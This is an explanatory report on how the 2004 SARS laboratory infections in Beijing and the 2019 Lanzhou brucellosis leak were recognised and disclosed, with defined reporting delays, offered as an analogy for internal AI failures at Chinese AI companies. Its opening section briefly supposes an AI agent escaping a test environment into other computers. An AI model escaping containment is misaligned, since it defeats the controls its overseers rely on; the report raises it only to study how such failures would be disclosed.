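# Disclosure of laboratory and biomanufacturing leaks in China, and what it suggests about failures inside Chinese AI companies

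## How a leak becomes known, and how to time its reporting

A laboratory leak is the accidental release of a disease-causing microbe (pathogen) from a laboratory or production plant, whether or not it infects anyone outside. Researchers have studied two such leaks in China closely. In 2004, staff at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome, a viral pneumonia) at work and started an outbreak. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006) counts eleven cases. In the summer of 2019, a state-owned vaccine plant in the north-western city of Lanzhou released *Brucella* bacteria with its waste gas, and more than 10,000 people had tested positive by the end of November 2020. The public heard about the Beijing leak weeks after it happened, and about the Lanzhou leak months after.

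Accidents also happen in frontier AI companies, which train AI models near the limit of current capability. For instance, an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, might get out of a test environment and into computers elsewhere. An internal AI failure is harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system during training, testing or use inside the company that built it. If one occurred at a Chinese company, who would make it public, and how long would that take? Laboratory leaks are relevant because the people who notice them first often work for the organisation at fault. The comparison is weakened by the fact that an escaped pathogen eventually puts people outside the organisation in hospital, whereas an AI failure may leave doctors with no patients to investigate.

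### What laboratories handle, and what a test shows

A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through work in a laboratory. Some of these infections are not laboratory leaks, such as when a researcher is infected through a pricked finger and recovers at home. A leak can also happen without any worker falling ill, such as when bacteria drift out of a factory vent.

Nobody knows how common either is. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) found reports of 70 leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to community cases and 29 to deaths. A survey cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists 309 incidents for 2000 to 2021 alone, because it also includes infections among laboratory staff. No such list is complete, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from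 1975-2016*, partly because the underlying case studies depend on laboratories reporting their own incidents. Delays calculated from the published record therefore cover only leaks that somebody eventually disclosed.

Laboratories guard against leaks by working at one of four biosafety levels. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from the US health agencies CDC and NIH, ranks the levels by the protection they give to staff, surroundings and community, and each level adds precautions to the one below. Level 1 is for well-known microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and staff usually work at an open bench. Level 2 is for moderate-risk agents that infect people who swallow them or get them through the skin. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when breathed in, so the laboratory controls its air as well as its surfaces.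 *Biosafety Levels*, a company's guide to the manual, describes level 4 as being for exotic agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening disease through the air and for which no treatment exists.

The biosafety level for a microbe follows from a risk assessment, so the same organism can call for different levels depending on the task, the volume and the concentration, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. One common reason for moving material to a lower level is inactivation, treatment meant to make a pathogen unable to infect. A laboratory might treat a virus with heat or chemicals at level 3 and then send it to colleagues who study its proteins on an ordinary bench. If the treatment fails, those colleagues are handling live virus without knowing it, which is the likeliest explanation of the Beijing infections. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety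 Manual*, from the biosafety association ABSA, lists validated inactivation as a requirement before samples go to another area. Inactivation also failed in 1955, when Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that it had not fully inactivated. Dhawan and colleagues give the toll as 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

The Lanzhou plant, by contrast, worked with live attenuated vaccine strains, which are bacteria that have been weakened but deliberately left alive. Only a living strain protects livestock against brucellosis, a disease that people catch from animals and that causes fever, fatigue and aching joints. The vaccine gives the animal a limited infection that makes it immune. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* (Vives-Soto, Puerta-García and colleagues, 2024) describes how people can catch the vaccine strain too, through the nose, mouth or eyes or from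 an accidental needle stick. It cites a 1962 trial in which 11 of 16 volunteers who received a strain called Rev.1 developed acute brucellosis, while 4 of 16 who received a milder strain, S19, had ill effects. The cattle vaccine used in China, A19, derives from S19.

The findings in both outbreaks depended on antibody tests. The body forms antibodies in the days and weeks after exposure to a microbe and may keep them long afterwards. A person with these antibodies in the blood is called seropositive. A positive test shows that the person was exposed, but not when, or whether they ever fell ill. It also can't distinguish a vaccine strain of *Brucella* from a wild one, which requires a genetic test. The share of seropositive people who are sick varies widely in the studies that Vives-Soto and colleagues reviewed. At a Spanish vaccine plant, 47 of 115 workers were seropositive and none was ill.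 In a vaccination campaign in Gansu, the province around Lanzhou, 51 people were seropositive and 48 of them had fatigue and sweating.

So a positive test is a reason to examine someone, but a diagnosis needs more evidence. Liang and colleagues describe the steps doctors used to diagnose SARS in Beijing in 2004. A suspected case had fever and breathing trouble, an abnormal chest X-ray, no rise in white blood cells, no real improvement on antibiotics, and recent contact with a SARS patient or travel to an affected area. Work in a virus laboratory was not on the list. A suspected case became probable after a positive antibody test in Beijing, and confirmed after a second positive from an outside reference laboratory. The Lanzhou figure is not based on any comparable process. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* records that the 10,528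 people in it were seropositive, and of the first 181 at a neighbouring institute, only one had symptoms. Dhawan and colleagues call all 10,528 "cases", but a positive antibody test alone can't show that they were.

### The stages of reporting and the three delays

A leak becomes known in five stages. The pathogen gets out (release), and someone works out what has happened (recognition). That person or the organisation tells superiors or the authorities (internal report). Officials then make their first statement to the public (public disclosure). Ideally, they later publish a corrected count of the people harmed.

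Three intervals measure how long this takes:

- The detection delay runs from the release, or from the first illness, until someone recognises what has happened.
- The disclosure delay runs from that recognition until public disclosure.
- The correction delay runs from the day the authorities hold a truer count of those harmed until the day they publish it.

An invented leak from a vaccine plant shows how to calculate them.

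| Date | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A filter fails and bacteria leave the plant | Release |
| 10 March | The first worker develops a fever | First illness |
| 31 March | A hospital identifies the bacterium and traces it to the plant | Recognition |
| 1 April | The plant's director tells the city health commission | Internal report |
| 12 May | The city government announces a leak and 20 seropositive people | Public disclosure |
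| 1 June | The city government receives test results showing 300 seropositive people | Truer count in official hands |
| 9 September | The city government publishes the figure of 300 | Corrected count |

The detection delay is 30 days counted from the release, or 21 counted from the first illness. Since the day of a release often stays unknown, a report of a real leak has to give the starting point along with the figure. The disclosure delay, from 31 March to 12 May, is 42 days. The correction delay, from 1 June to 9 September, is 100 days. The 20 days between the announcement and the new test results don't count toward any of the three delays, because the government did not yet have the larger number. Readers can fairly ask why testing took so long, but slow testing is a different problem from withholding a result.

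In this example the internal report took one day. The director did what a good reporting system requires, but the public still waited another 41 days. An organisation that reports upward quickly won't necessarily tell the public quickly, and much of the confusion about whether an organisation "reported" an accident comes from using that word for both.

The 7-1-7 target, a widely used yardstick for outbreaks, does not make this distinction. Under it, health services should detect a threat within 7 days, notify a public health authority within 1 day of that, and complete seven early response actions within another 7. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in five countries and found a median of 6 days to detection and 0 days to notification. Communication with affected communities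 counts as one of the seven later actions, not as notification. The invented plant would miss the 7-day target for detection but meet the 1-day target for notification.

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, come closer because they timed public communication. Across about 340 outbreaks, the median time from the start of the outbreak was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public communication, official or not. By that method, the invented leak would have a communication delay of 63 days. They left out laboratory accidents, but their figures still give a rough sense of scale. They also grouped the outbreaks by how democratic the country's government was, and saw no noteworthy trend in either measure. But subtracting the median time to discovery from the median time to communication gives a gap of 6 days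 in the most democratic quarter, 8.5 and 12 days in the middle two, and 22.5 days in the least democratic, which had the fastest discovery. Subtracting medians is crude, and their "discovery" can be as early as a first visit to a doctor, so this is only a hint that the time between discovering an outbreak and telling the public is worth measuring separately.

Dates are harder to establish for real leaks than in a table. Someone recognizes a leak on a specific day, but outsiders may learn that date only from a later investigation. The correction delay is even harder to establish because it depends on when an official received a figure. If the record gives only the date of a later document, the true delay may be longer than the calculated one.

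### Who reports to whom in China

Five kinds of organisation appear in the Chinese cases.

- A research institute runs the laboratory and employs the people who may fall ill in it.
- A disease control centre tests samples and traces infections for its district, city or province or for the whole country; in Chongqing in 2020, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine*, recount, the city's centre received a report of 15 seropositive employees at a biological products company and investigated it with the local health department.
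- The health ministry, since 2018 the National Health Commission, sets national rules for disease reporting and informs the World Health Organization (WHO), while health bureaus or commissions do its work in provinces and cities.
- City and provincial governments run their territory, including the health officials in it.
- A state-owned company makes and sells products, such as the vaccines in Lanzhou, with the state as its owner.

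One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. The virology institute in Beijing was part of the national disease control centre, so the agency responsible for tracing dangerous infections also ran the laboratory that caused some of them.

The ministry has less power than its place at the top of this structure suggests. According to *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004), a chapter in a US Institute of Medicine workshop volume, provincial governments decided the size, staff and budget of their own health bureaus, and ministry documents bound those bureaus less than orders from their own government did. Officials at every level also had reason to play down problems when reporting to their superiors, because a mishap on their territory could keep them from being promoted. A health bureau that receives an internal report therefore answers to a local government that has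 its own interest in whether and when the public hears about it.

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002, and the epidemic went on to infect 8,096 people worldwide and kill 774, including 349 in mainland China, according to the WHO figures in CIDRAP's *Suspected SARS case reported in Beijing*. On 27 January 2003 a team of experts sent its findings to the provincial health bureau in a report marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. State secrecy rules barred doctors and journalists from writing about an infectious disease before the ministry announced it. Only after a wave of text messages about a "deadly flu" on 8 February did a notice appear in the local press, on the 10th, and officials held press conferences the next day. Beijing's city government hid its SARS numbers from both the public and the party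 leadership until April. The leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing on 20 April, and by the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials, according to an estimate that the Institute of Medicine chapter repeats. New emergency regulations in May required officials to report such events promptly and truthfully, but gave the public no matching right to know. Health offices across the country kept filing daily SARS reports until 1 April 2004, according to Liang and colleagues, or until 1 June, according to CIDRAP's *China cancels SARS emergency measures* (2004). By either account, officials were still watching for SARS when a student at the virology institute developed a fever on 25 March.

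## The SARS infections at the Beijing virology institute, 2004

The National Institute of Virology stored live SARS virus in a five-storey building in an old residential part of Beijing, with exhaust vents a few metres from people's homes. It had China's first level 3 laboratory, and in 2003 the health ministry had allowed it and five other institutions to keep samples of the virus. Much of what outsiders know about daily work there comes from Chinese newspapers and magazines whose reporters spoke to insiders in the spring and summer of 2004. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Demaneuf, 2020) summarises those articles. Demaneuf wrote it for DRASTIC, a group that campaigns over the origins of COVID-19, and he suspects the institute of a cover-up. His summaries are useful, but his conclusions need checking against what the ministry and WHO published at the time.

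### From the level 3 laboratory to an ordinary room

The infections began in the institute's Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory, which normally worked on gut viruses. By early 2004 some of its researchers were also studying SARS. Demaneuf links this to an embarrassment the year before, when the laboratory's senior scientist wrongly blamed the epidemic on chlamydia, a kind of bacterium, but this motive is a guess. The ministry found that the laboratory had taken on a project outside its field and that its staff did not know the virus well.

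Researchers had to inactivate SARS virus before working on it outside the level 3 laboratory. Liang and colleagues report that staff mixed live virus with two detergents and left it in an ice bath for 30 minutes. Detergent breaks up the fatty envelope around a coronavirus, and a virus without its envelope can't infect a cell, so the idea was sound. But nobody had measured whether this mixture destroyed all of the virus under these conditions, and nobody tested each new batch before it left the level 3 laboratory. According to the ministry's findings, which Demaneuf reproduces, the department's director approved the method himself, without having the academic committee validate it.

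Researchers then used the treated virus in an ordinary laboratory several times in the first months of 2004. In July the newspaper *Southern Weekend* reported that a doctoral student regularly took samples from a refrigerator and carried them into the room next door, which housed an electron microscope. The refrigerator stood in the corridor because the laboratory had no space for it. The business magazine *Caijing* reported that the refrigerator had a padlock and a seal, and that two people kept the key. A Peking University professor who had often visited told another magazine, *Xinmin Weekly*, that the rooms held about three times as many people as they should. *Caijing* also found that only 20 or 30 of the more than 200 people doing research at the institute were certified for level 3 work.

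These details come from unnamed insiders, and nobody has confirmed them individually, but they fit what the foreign investigators saw. CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported that WHO said on 18 May it had "serious concerns" about where the institute had handled and stored its SARS samples.

The institute also had warnings. Researchers in Singapore and Taipei caught SARS at work in the second half of 2003, and on 18 December the Chinese ministry ordered tighter control of virus samples and began inspecting the country's level 3 laboratories. That week, a Beijing newspaper cited the institute as an example of strict procedure. In February 2004, according to Chinese press reports that Demaneuf cites, ministry officials inspected its level 3 laboratory and found problems. They asked the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC),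 the national agency that ran the institute, for a plan to fix them, but the agency did not seriously carry out the request.

### The patients

Two researchers in the Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory fell ill around 8 February with symptoms including high fever and diarrhoea. They sought treatment at two large Beijing hospitals. No doctor diagnosed SARS, although health offices across the country were still filing daily SARS reports. Both researchers recovered and, as far as anyone knows, infected nobody else.

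A 26-year-old postgraduate from Anhui Medical University came to the same laboratory on 7 March for a short placement. She studied respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections, and had no permission to enter the level 3 laboratory. On 23 March she took a train home to Hefei, about 1,000 kilometres away, and two days later she had a fever and body aches. She tried cold medicine and antibiotics, then went back to Beijing by train. Jiangong Hospital admitted her with pneumonia on 29 March. Her mother, a physician, joined her on 31 March, and on 2 April they took the train to Anhui, where two more hospitals treated the student in turn.

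People at the institute knew that the student was ill. According to *Caijing*, they did not suspect SARS, and they stopped looking into her illness once her mother had taken her home. The student did not suspect SARS either, even after her mother died. She told reporters that she had never been in a laboratory that stored the virus. Her colleagues believed that the samples around her were harmless, so as far as they knew, there was no accident to report.

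Her mother developed a fever on 8 April. Doctors in Hefei treated her for viral pneumonia without finding its cause, and she died on 19 April.

The 20-year-old nurse who had looked after the student at Jiangong Hospital fell ill on 5 or 6 April (Liang and colleagues give both dates) and went to her own hospital's fever clinic. An X-ray showed inflammation in the upper right lung, and a blood test showed a raised white cell count, which made SARS seem less likely. The doctors diagnosed a lung infection and prescribed antibiotics. On 8 April a panel of doctors looked at the X-ray again, thought tuberculosis very likely, and advised adding drugs against it. She did not improve. On 14 April another panel diagnosed severe pneumonia and sent her to Peking University People's Hospital, where staff isolated her in intensive care.

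The staff there took the nurse's history and found no contact with a SARS patient, which was correct as far as anyone knew that day. She had nursed a feverish young woman from a virus laboratory for several days, but nobody had diagnosed the woman with SARS. The contact criterion could only work if doctors had already recognised SARS in the person who infected the patient. Meanwhile, the nurse had shared a room at Jiangong Hospital with other patients, and three relatives had come to care for her.

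The last of the infected researchers was a 31-year-old postdoc in the Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory, who developed a fever on 17 April. He had not had close contact with the student, and he fell ill 15 days after she left Beijing. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) gives 10 days as the generally accepted maximum incubation period for SARS, so he almost certainly caught the virus separately. WHO's spokesman in Beijing told Walgate on 26 April that the two had caught it "apparently in two separate incidents" (*SARS escaped Beijing lab twice*).

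The dates below are mainly those of Liang and colleagues.

| Person | Source of infection | First symptoms | Doctors suspected SARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Laboratory | Early February | Not until antibody tests in May |
| Student | Laboratory | 25 March | 23 April |
| Nurse | Student | 5 April | 22 April |
| Student's mother | Student | 8 April | 23 April |
| Nurse's aunt | Nurse | 16 April | 25 April |
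| Postdoc | Laboratory | 17 April | 23 April |
| Nurse's mother | Nurse | 17 April | 25 April |
| Companion of a fellow patient | Nurse | 18 April | 25 April |
| Nurse's father | Nurse | 19 April | 25 April |
| Fellow patient, a retired doctor | Nurse | 19 April | 26 April |

There were nine cases without the two researchers from February, and eleven with them. The ministry and WHO used nine throughout the spring. In both counts, the student infected two people and the nurse infected five. Liang and colleagues describe the retired doctor's companion as another patient, whereas Demaneuf identifies her as the doctor's daughter-in-law, who had accompanied her to the ward.

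### Recognition and the first announcements

Doctors treating the nurse and the student's family raised the alarm. At People's Hospital in Beijing, a new X-ray of the nurse on 19 April showed changes typical of SARS. Her blood tested positive for antibodies on 21 April, and the hospital reported the result to the disease control centre in its district, Xicheng. In Hefei, the death of the student's mother on 19 April led the local health department to start its SARS warning procedure, according to a Chinese consular notice that Demaneuf cites. CIDRAP's *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the student's blood also tested positive on 21 April.

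Two hospitals a day's train ride apart therefore had the evidence on the same day. The institute employed people who had studied the virus for a year, but the published accounts contain no mention of it helping to recognise the outbreak.

The authorities then acted quickly. On 22 April the ministry told WHO about the nurse's suspected case, and the public heard about it the same day. On 23 April the ministry announced the cases of the student, her mother and the postdoc, and said that it had closed the laboratory. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that day, two days after the blood tests, that the new cases might have resulted from a laboratory infection. A vice-minister of health promised to keep the public informed. A year earlier, by contrast, Beijing's city government had hidden its SARS figures for weeks.

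The ministry could have announced the cases without mentioning the laboratory, at least for a while, but the connection would have been hard to hide. The first four patients included two researchers from the same laboratory and the mother of one of them, and doctors and officials in two provinces had their details. By then WHO also knew of the outbreak, and on 23 April it publicly noted that the institute was studying the SARS virus.

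Contact tracing started at once. From 23 April to 10 May, the authorities in Beijing quarantined 747 people who had been in contact with a patient in hospital or might have been exposed to the virus at the institute. The authorities in Anhui quarantined 115 people between 23 April and 7 May. Each person had to stay in quarantine for 14 days. The figure of 747 covers the whole city, although Dhawan and colleagues place all of them at the institute. *Caijing* reported that more than 260 people from the institute, including family members, had been quarantined by the end of April. Of these, 145 went to a resort outside Beijing and 24 to a chest hospital. A few staff stayed inside the closed building to look after laboratory animals and essential experiments.

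Officials also announced temperature checks on travellers at the borders and the disinfection of public buildings. They had reason to fear a larger outbreak, because before anyone suspected SARS, seven hospitals had treated or assessed the patients in open wards, and the student had made several long train journeys, two of them after her fever began. None of her fellow passengers is known to have fallen ill, and the nurse was the only health worker who caught the virus from a patient. The last patients fell ill on 19 April, and WHO declared the outbreak contained on 18 May.

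### What the investigation established

WHO sent a team at the ministry's request, and its first members had reached Beijing by 28 April. Members of a joint WHO-Chinese team entered the institute in full protective clothing on 30 April and 4 May. CIDRAP's *Ill Chinese lab workers didn't handle SARS virus* (2004) reports that researchers at the institute had experimented with live SARS virus in February and March but that, as far as anyone knew, neither the student nor the postdoc had. WHO wrote in its *Disease Outbreak News* of 5 May that no single source or mistake seemed likely to explain both infections. Chinese investigators collected samples from around the building, and a WHO laboratory in Hong Kong analysed them as well.

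On 12 May the ministry appointed a panel of seven Chinese experts to find the cause. They came from the military's medical academy, Beijing's disease control centre and China CDC, the agency that ran the institute.

The question was still open a week later, on 18 May, when WHO said that an exact answer might never emerge. Angela Merianos, a WHO specialist who had visited the institute, told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization that the route of infection was unknown, but that working practices in the institute's "lower level labs have room for improvement" (*SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*, 2004).

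In May, investigators tested the blood of the institute's staff for SARS antibodies and found them in two more people, the researchers who had been ill in February. All four infected researchers worked in the same ordinary laboratory, so attention shifted from the level 3 laboratory, where staff knowingly handled live virus, to the supposedly inactivated material they had taken out of it.

The ministry released its findings on 1 July. WHO followed with a statement, which Liang and colleagues date to 2 July and Infection Control Today (2004) reprinted. Both named the institute as the most likely source and failed inactivation as the most likely cause.

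The evidence that the outbreak started at the institute is close to conclusive. Four people in one laboratory had antibodies to a virus that was otherwise almost absent from China. The only other patients in the country since the summer of 2003 were four people in Guangdong, far to the south, who had mild illnesses and infected nobody. Investigators also recovered a fragment of the virus's genetic material from fluid around the mother's lungs, and it closely matched a strain that the ordinary laboratory used. A match on a fragment would not be enough on its own, but the mother, who had never worked at the institute, had a daughter who had.

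The evidence for failed inactivation is more circumstantial. Neither the student nor the postdoc had entered the level 3 laboratory in 2004, and nobody was known to have worked with live virus in the ordinary laboratory. Researchers had used the treated virus there on dates that fitted when all four must have caught SARS, and nobody had validated the treatment. Each point is consistent with a batch that still contained live virus. In early July, however, WHO was still recommending further work to check whether the method destroyed the virus, and said it could not fully exclude other explanations.

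One of the researchers who fell ill in February had been inside the level 3 laboratory and might have caught SARS there from live virus. The ministry found that staff had often broken a rule against working there alone, so there may have been no witness to an accident. Liang and colleagues report no evidence that this researcher infected the student or the postdoc, and the dates make it very unlikely, since the student arrived a month after the February illnesses.

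No investigator could say which sample or surface infected any of the four researchers. *Southern Weekend* reported that the doctoral student contaminated the microscope room with her samples, and Dhawan and colleagues repeat this but say official reports suggest it. Their source, Demaneuf, took the circumstances from the newspaper and its informants because he found the official reports too vague to follow. Dhawan and colleagues also count four escapes from a level 3 laboratory, although WHO placed all four infected researchers in the ordinary laboratory. WHO said in July that it had not received all the detailed information and that nobody had yet thoroughly assessed every practice at the institute.

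### What the institute knew about the February illnesses

If the two February illnesses had prompted blood tests within a few weeks, the institute could have learned at about the time the student arrived that its inactivation method was unsafe. So what people there knew, and when they told anyone, matters more than most details of the case, but the published accounts disagree on this.

Dhawan and colleagues write that the joint report by WHO and China left out the two February cases, and that WHO acknowledged them only in October 2004. They suggest that the institute may have withheld the cases, since both researchers had been in hospital and the infections were "known prior to the antigen testing". For the October date, they cite WHO's *SARS Risk Assessment and Preparedness Framework*. Demaneuf also writes that WHO did not mention the two researchers at the time.

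WHO's July statement shows that this is wrong. It refers to at least four people who may have caught SARS at the institute, including two "additional laboratory workers" who seemed to have had a SARS-like illness in early February and had recently tested positive for antibodies. Dhawan and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues for these cases, and Liang and colleagues cite the WHO statement. The October framework repeated what WHO had made public three months earlier.

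The public had heard even sooner, on 21 May, when *Caijing* reported, under a headline about two more infected people, that tests had identified the February cases. According to Demaneuf, the ministry's July findings mentioned that the two had tested positive, but not that they had been ill in February, and its table of patients still listed only nine. The title of its analysis restricted it to the outbreak of 22 April, which gave officials a formal reason to leave out the two earlier cases. A reader of the ministry's version could therefore have missed that the laboratory had infected people two months before the outbreak, which WHO's version made clear.

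So the institute's superiors did not keep the cases hidden until October, but somebody at the institute may have hidden them in February. The most relevant evidence is the ministry's finding that the laboratory had broken the rules on monitoring staff health and reporting accidents. Two of its staff had developed fevers, and one had spent two weeks in hospital, yet nobody at the laboratory had paid attention or made a report. The ministry's summary does not name the two, but the description fits the February pair better than anyone else. Radio Free Asia's *Top Chinese Disease Expert Quits over SARS Outbreak* (2004) relays the same finding from Xinhua, that the laboratory "failed to report unusual health conditions among staff".

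There was no internal report, although the rules required one. This does not show that anyone at the institute recognised SARS. Dhawan and colleagues' argument from the hospital stay conflates the failure to report with recognition of the disease. People in the laboratory would have known from their colleague's two weeks in hospital that she was seriously ill, but not why, especially when her own doctors had not worked it out. Demaneuf concedes that it is unclear whether the institute knew about the cases before May.

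He also suspects that the ministry's inspection in February may have been a response to the two illnesses. Nothing he cites supports this over the more ordinary explanation he gives, which is that the ministry had been inspecting level 3 laboratories since late December because of the infection in Taipei. If officials had come because they suspected SARS, they would probably have tested the laboratory's staff, but investigators did that only in May.

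The evidence suggests that the institute didn't know its staff had SARS, but that doesn't excuse it. Staff in a laboratory that used SARS virus had fevers, and a simple rule to report and test every such fever would have caught the infections even if nobody suspected SARS. Liang and colleagues likewise recommend strict health surveillance for people who work with dangerous microbes, designated hospitals for them, and an immediate report to the authorities when more than one colleague has the same symptoms.

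### Criticism, resignations and praise

*Caijing* reported the February cases, and its editor, Hu Shuli, called for the leaders of China CDC to resign. She wrote that officials had failed to consider early enough that the sick students might have SARS, "even when they had high fevers". It was unusual for a Chinese magazine to demand resignations at a national agency, and the ministry had not yet published its findings. AsiaNews' *Sars Update* quotes her article alongside praise for the government's openness.

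China CDC's director, Li Liming, and his deputy, Yang Xiaoguang, resigned on 1 July, the day of the ministry's findings. The ministry also removed the institute's director, his deputy and the head of the diarrhoea department from their posts. It classed the outbreak as a major incident caused by negligence. At a staff meeting, Li apologised to the government and the people and said there was no excuse, because the laboratory infections in Singapore and Taiwan had not spread to anyone else.

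Demaneuf regards these punishments as mostly symbolic, and several of the officials did later hold senior posts. The institute's former deputy director had his old title back by 2012, and the former head of the diarrhoea department later ran a laboratory elsewhere. The department's senior scientist received no sanction, and neither did the doctoral student whose samples *Southern Weekend* had described. But those careers recovered years later. In 2004, the head of another laboratory would have seen five people lose their positions over an accident. That could encourage stricter safety, but it could also make the next director less willing to report a fever, and the record of this case can't show which effect was stronger.

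The government also used the outbreak to tighten its rules, partly through a new regulation on laboratories that handle pathogens. It was less open about the accident itself. Antony Della-Porta, an Australian biosafety expert who had led WHO's investigations in Singapore and Taiwan, told *Science* magazine that he had hoped for "a full, more open account of what happened". Singapore's government had published his panel's report, which listed the laboratory's faults, but for Beijing, Demaneuf could find only extracts of the ministry's analysis.

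WHO judged the response much more favourably. Shigeru Omi, its regional director, said in July that the Chinese authorities had "acted swiftly and effectively to control the outbreak once the alarm had been raised". He said they had traced contacts extensively within hours. Liang and colleagues repeat this judgement. Liang was a deputy head of Beijing's health bureau and its spokesman during the outbreak, so he was in part assessing his own work, but the outcome supports his view. Nobody fell ill after 19 April, and the authorities had found every known patient within a week of the first announcement.

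WHO limited this praise, however, to the period from 21 April onwards, when the hospital in Beijing had a positive blood test. In the same statement, WHO criticised the late detection of the first cases, which had allowed two further generations of infection, and the ministry accepted the criticism. By the time the alarm was raised, the student had been ill for almost four weeks, her mother was dead, and all nine people in the outbreak already had symptoms.

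## The brucellosis leak in Lanzhou, 2019 to 2020

The Lanzhou Biopharmaceutical Plant made livestock vaccines on the north-eastern edge of Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. It belonged to China Animal Husbandry Industry, a state-owned company listed in Shanghai. More than 10,000 people lived within a kilometre of the plant, according to *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese news organisation Caixin and the main source on what happened to those people. The Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, which works on foot-and-mouth disease, stood less than 500 metres north of the plant.

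Because the plant worked with live bacteria, the neighbours' safety depended on how well it treated the air that left the building.

### Expired disinfectant

The official account comes from a joint notice that the province's health commission and agriculture department and the city government issued on 26 December 2019. *甘肃通报兰州兽研所布病事件* (2019), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reprints it in full. The plant grew *Brucella* in fermentation tanks, and waste gas from the tanks carried droplets of the liquid. Disinfectant was supposed to kill the bacteria before the gas reached the open air, but from 24 July to 20 August the plant used expired disinfectant, and some of the bacteria survived. The droplets formed an aerosol, a fine mist that the prevailing south-east wind carried to the institute. People there breathed it in or got it in their eyes, nose or mouth.

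Officials did not say when the disinfectant had expired or why the release ended on 20 August. They did say that the plant had passed nine inspections under the manufacturing standard for veterinary medicines, and that every batch of its brucellosis vaccine since 2016 had passed the required checks. But batch checks test only the vaccine, so a plant can pass them while live bacteria escape through its exhaust.

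People living nearby began to have fevers and joint pain around September. One was a 40-year-old shopkeeper whom Caixin calls Gao Hong (its article uses pseudonyms for all residents and students). Cold remedies did not help her, and doctors at several hospitals treated her for arthritis. The symptoms of brucellosis resemble those of flu and rheumatism, and the disease was rare in Lanzhou, which had recorded 0.80 cases per 100,000 people in 2018. Those cases were most likely among people who worked with animals, so doctors had little reason to suspect brucellosis in a shopkeeper.

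### The students who tested positive

The infections were first noticed at the institute. Students there told Caixin that a researcher found infected laboratory mice in mid-November, and that two students on the project then got tested. Both had tested positive for *Brucella* antibodies by 28 November. Two more members of their team tested positive the next day. The whole team then took the test, and worried students from other groups went to hospitals and disease control centres on their own initiative.

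The institute looked like the source because of the mice. It closed its laboratories and searched the building. But some of the people who tested positive had never worked with animals, and officials later reported that they had tested both the animals the institute kept and those it had sold, and found no evidence that these had caused the infections. The students' story may still be true, since mice in the same building could have breathed the same air, but nobody has published a test of this.

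A better clue came from Heilongjiang, a province in the far north-east. On 7 December its disease control centre noticed six cases of brucellosis that a hospital had entered in the national reporting system. All six were graduate students of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, the Lanzhou institute's parent body. The province published its findings on 10 December, and FluTrackers' *Heilongjiang Health Commission notified some students of Brucella antibody* (2019) contains a translation. Of 49 students examined, 37 had worked briefly at the institute in August, and 13 of those had Brucella antibodies. The other 12, who had not been there in August, had none.

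If the infections had nothing to do with Lanzhou, the chance of all 13 being among those 37 students would be between 1 and 2 per cent. So by 10 December, anyone who read the Heilongjiang notice could work out that the exposure had probably happened in Lanzhou around August, more than three months before the first positive test at the institute. But they could not have traced it to the plant from the notice, which attributed the infections to the students' work with animals.

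More than 40 experts from the national health and agriculture ministries joined local investigators in Lanzhou. They inspected the institute and the plant and took samples from the laboratories, the canteen and the area around the plant. They also tested serum that the institute had kept from each year's new graduate students since 2016, which could show whether a student had arrived with antibodies. The notice of 26 December gives the experts' conclusion but not the results of most of these tests. They traced the outbreak to the plant using the expired disinfectant, the production dates and the wind. This evidence is indirect, and a genetic match between bacteria from a patient and a vaccine strain would have strengthened it. But the Heilongjiang students fit the experts' conclusion well, and so do the thousands of residents around the plant who later tested positive.

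### What officials said before 26 December

News of the infections was spreading online by early December. On a Friday, apparently 6 December, the institute published a statement, which Sixth Tone's *96 Chinese Veterinary Researchers Infected With Brucellosis* summarises. The institute confirmed that several graduate students had tested positive on 28 November, and said that it had closed the affected laboratories and that national and local health authorities were investigating. The following Monday, an official at the city's health commission told Sixth Tone that the number of infections had reached 96. According to the article, the source was still unclear and nobody had symptoms.

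Also that Friday, the city's health commission announced precautions to keep brucellosis from threatening neighbouring communities. The neighbours had already been breathing the same air as the students since July, and some had been ill for three months. The commission may well not have known this, but its announcement gave residents no reason to connect their own fevers with the news from the institute.

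The public therefore heard about the infections in early December and about the leak on 26 December. The notice of 26 December mentions that the workshop that made the brucellosis vaccine had stopped production on 7 December, but doesn't explain who stopped it or why. Investigators might have ordered this as a precaution, or managers might have checked their own records and found the expired disinfectant. A coincidence is possible but seems less likely, because production stopped so soon after the institute's statement. At least one person therefore seems to have suspected the plant 19 days before residents were told about the leak.

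Officials would not have needed proof against the plant to publish a notice asking anyone in the area with a lasting fever to get a *Brucella* test. They had fair reasons to hold back their suspicion of the plant itself for a while, because blaming the wrong factory does real damage and the experts needed time to examine the plant.

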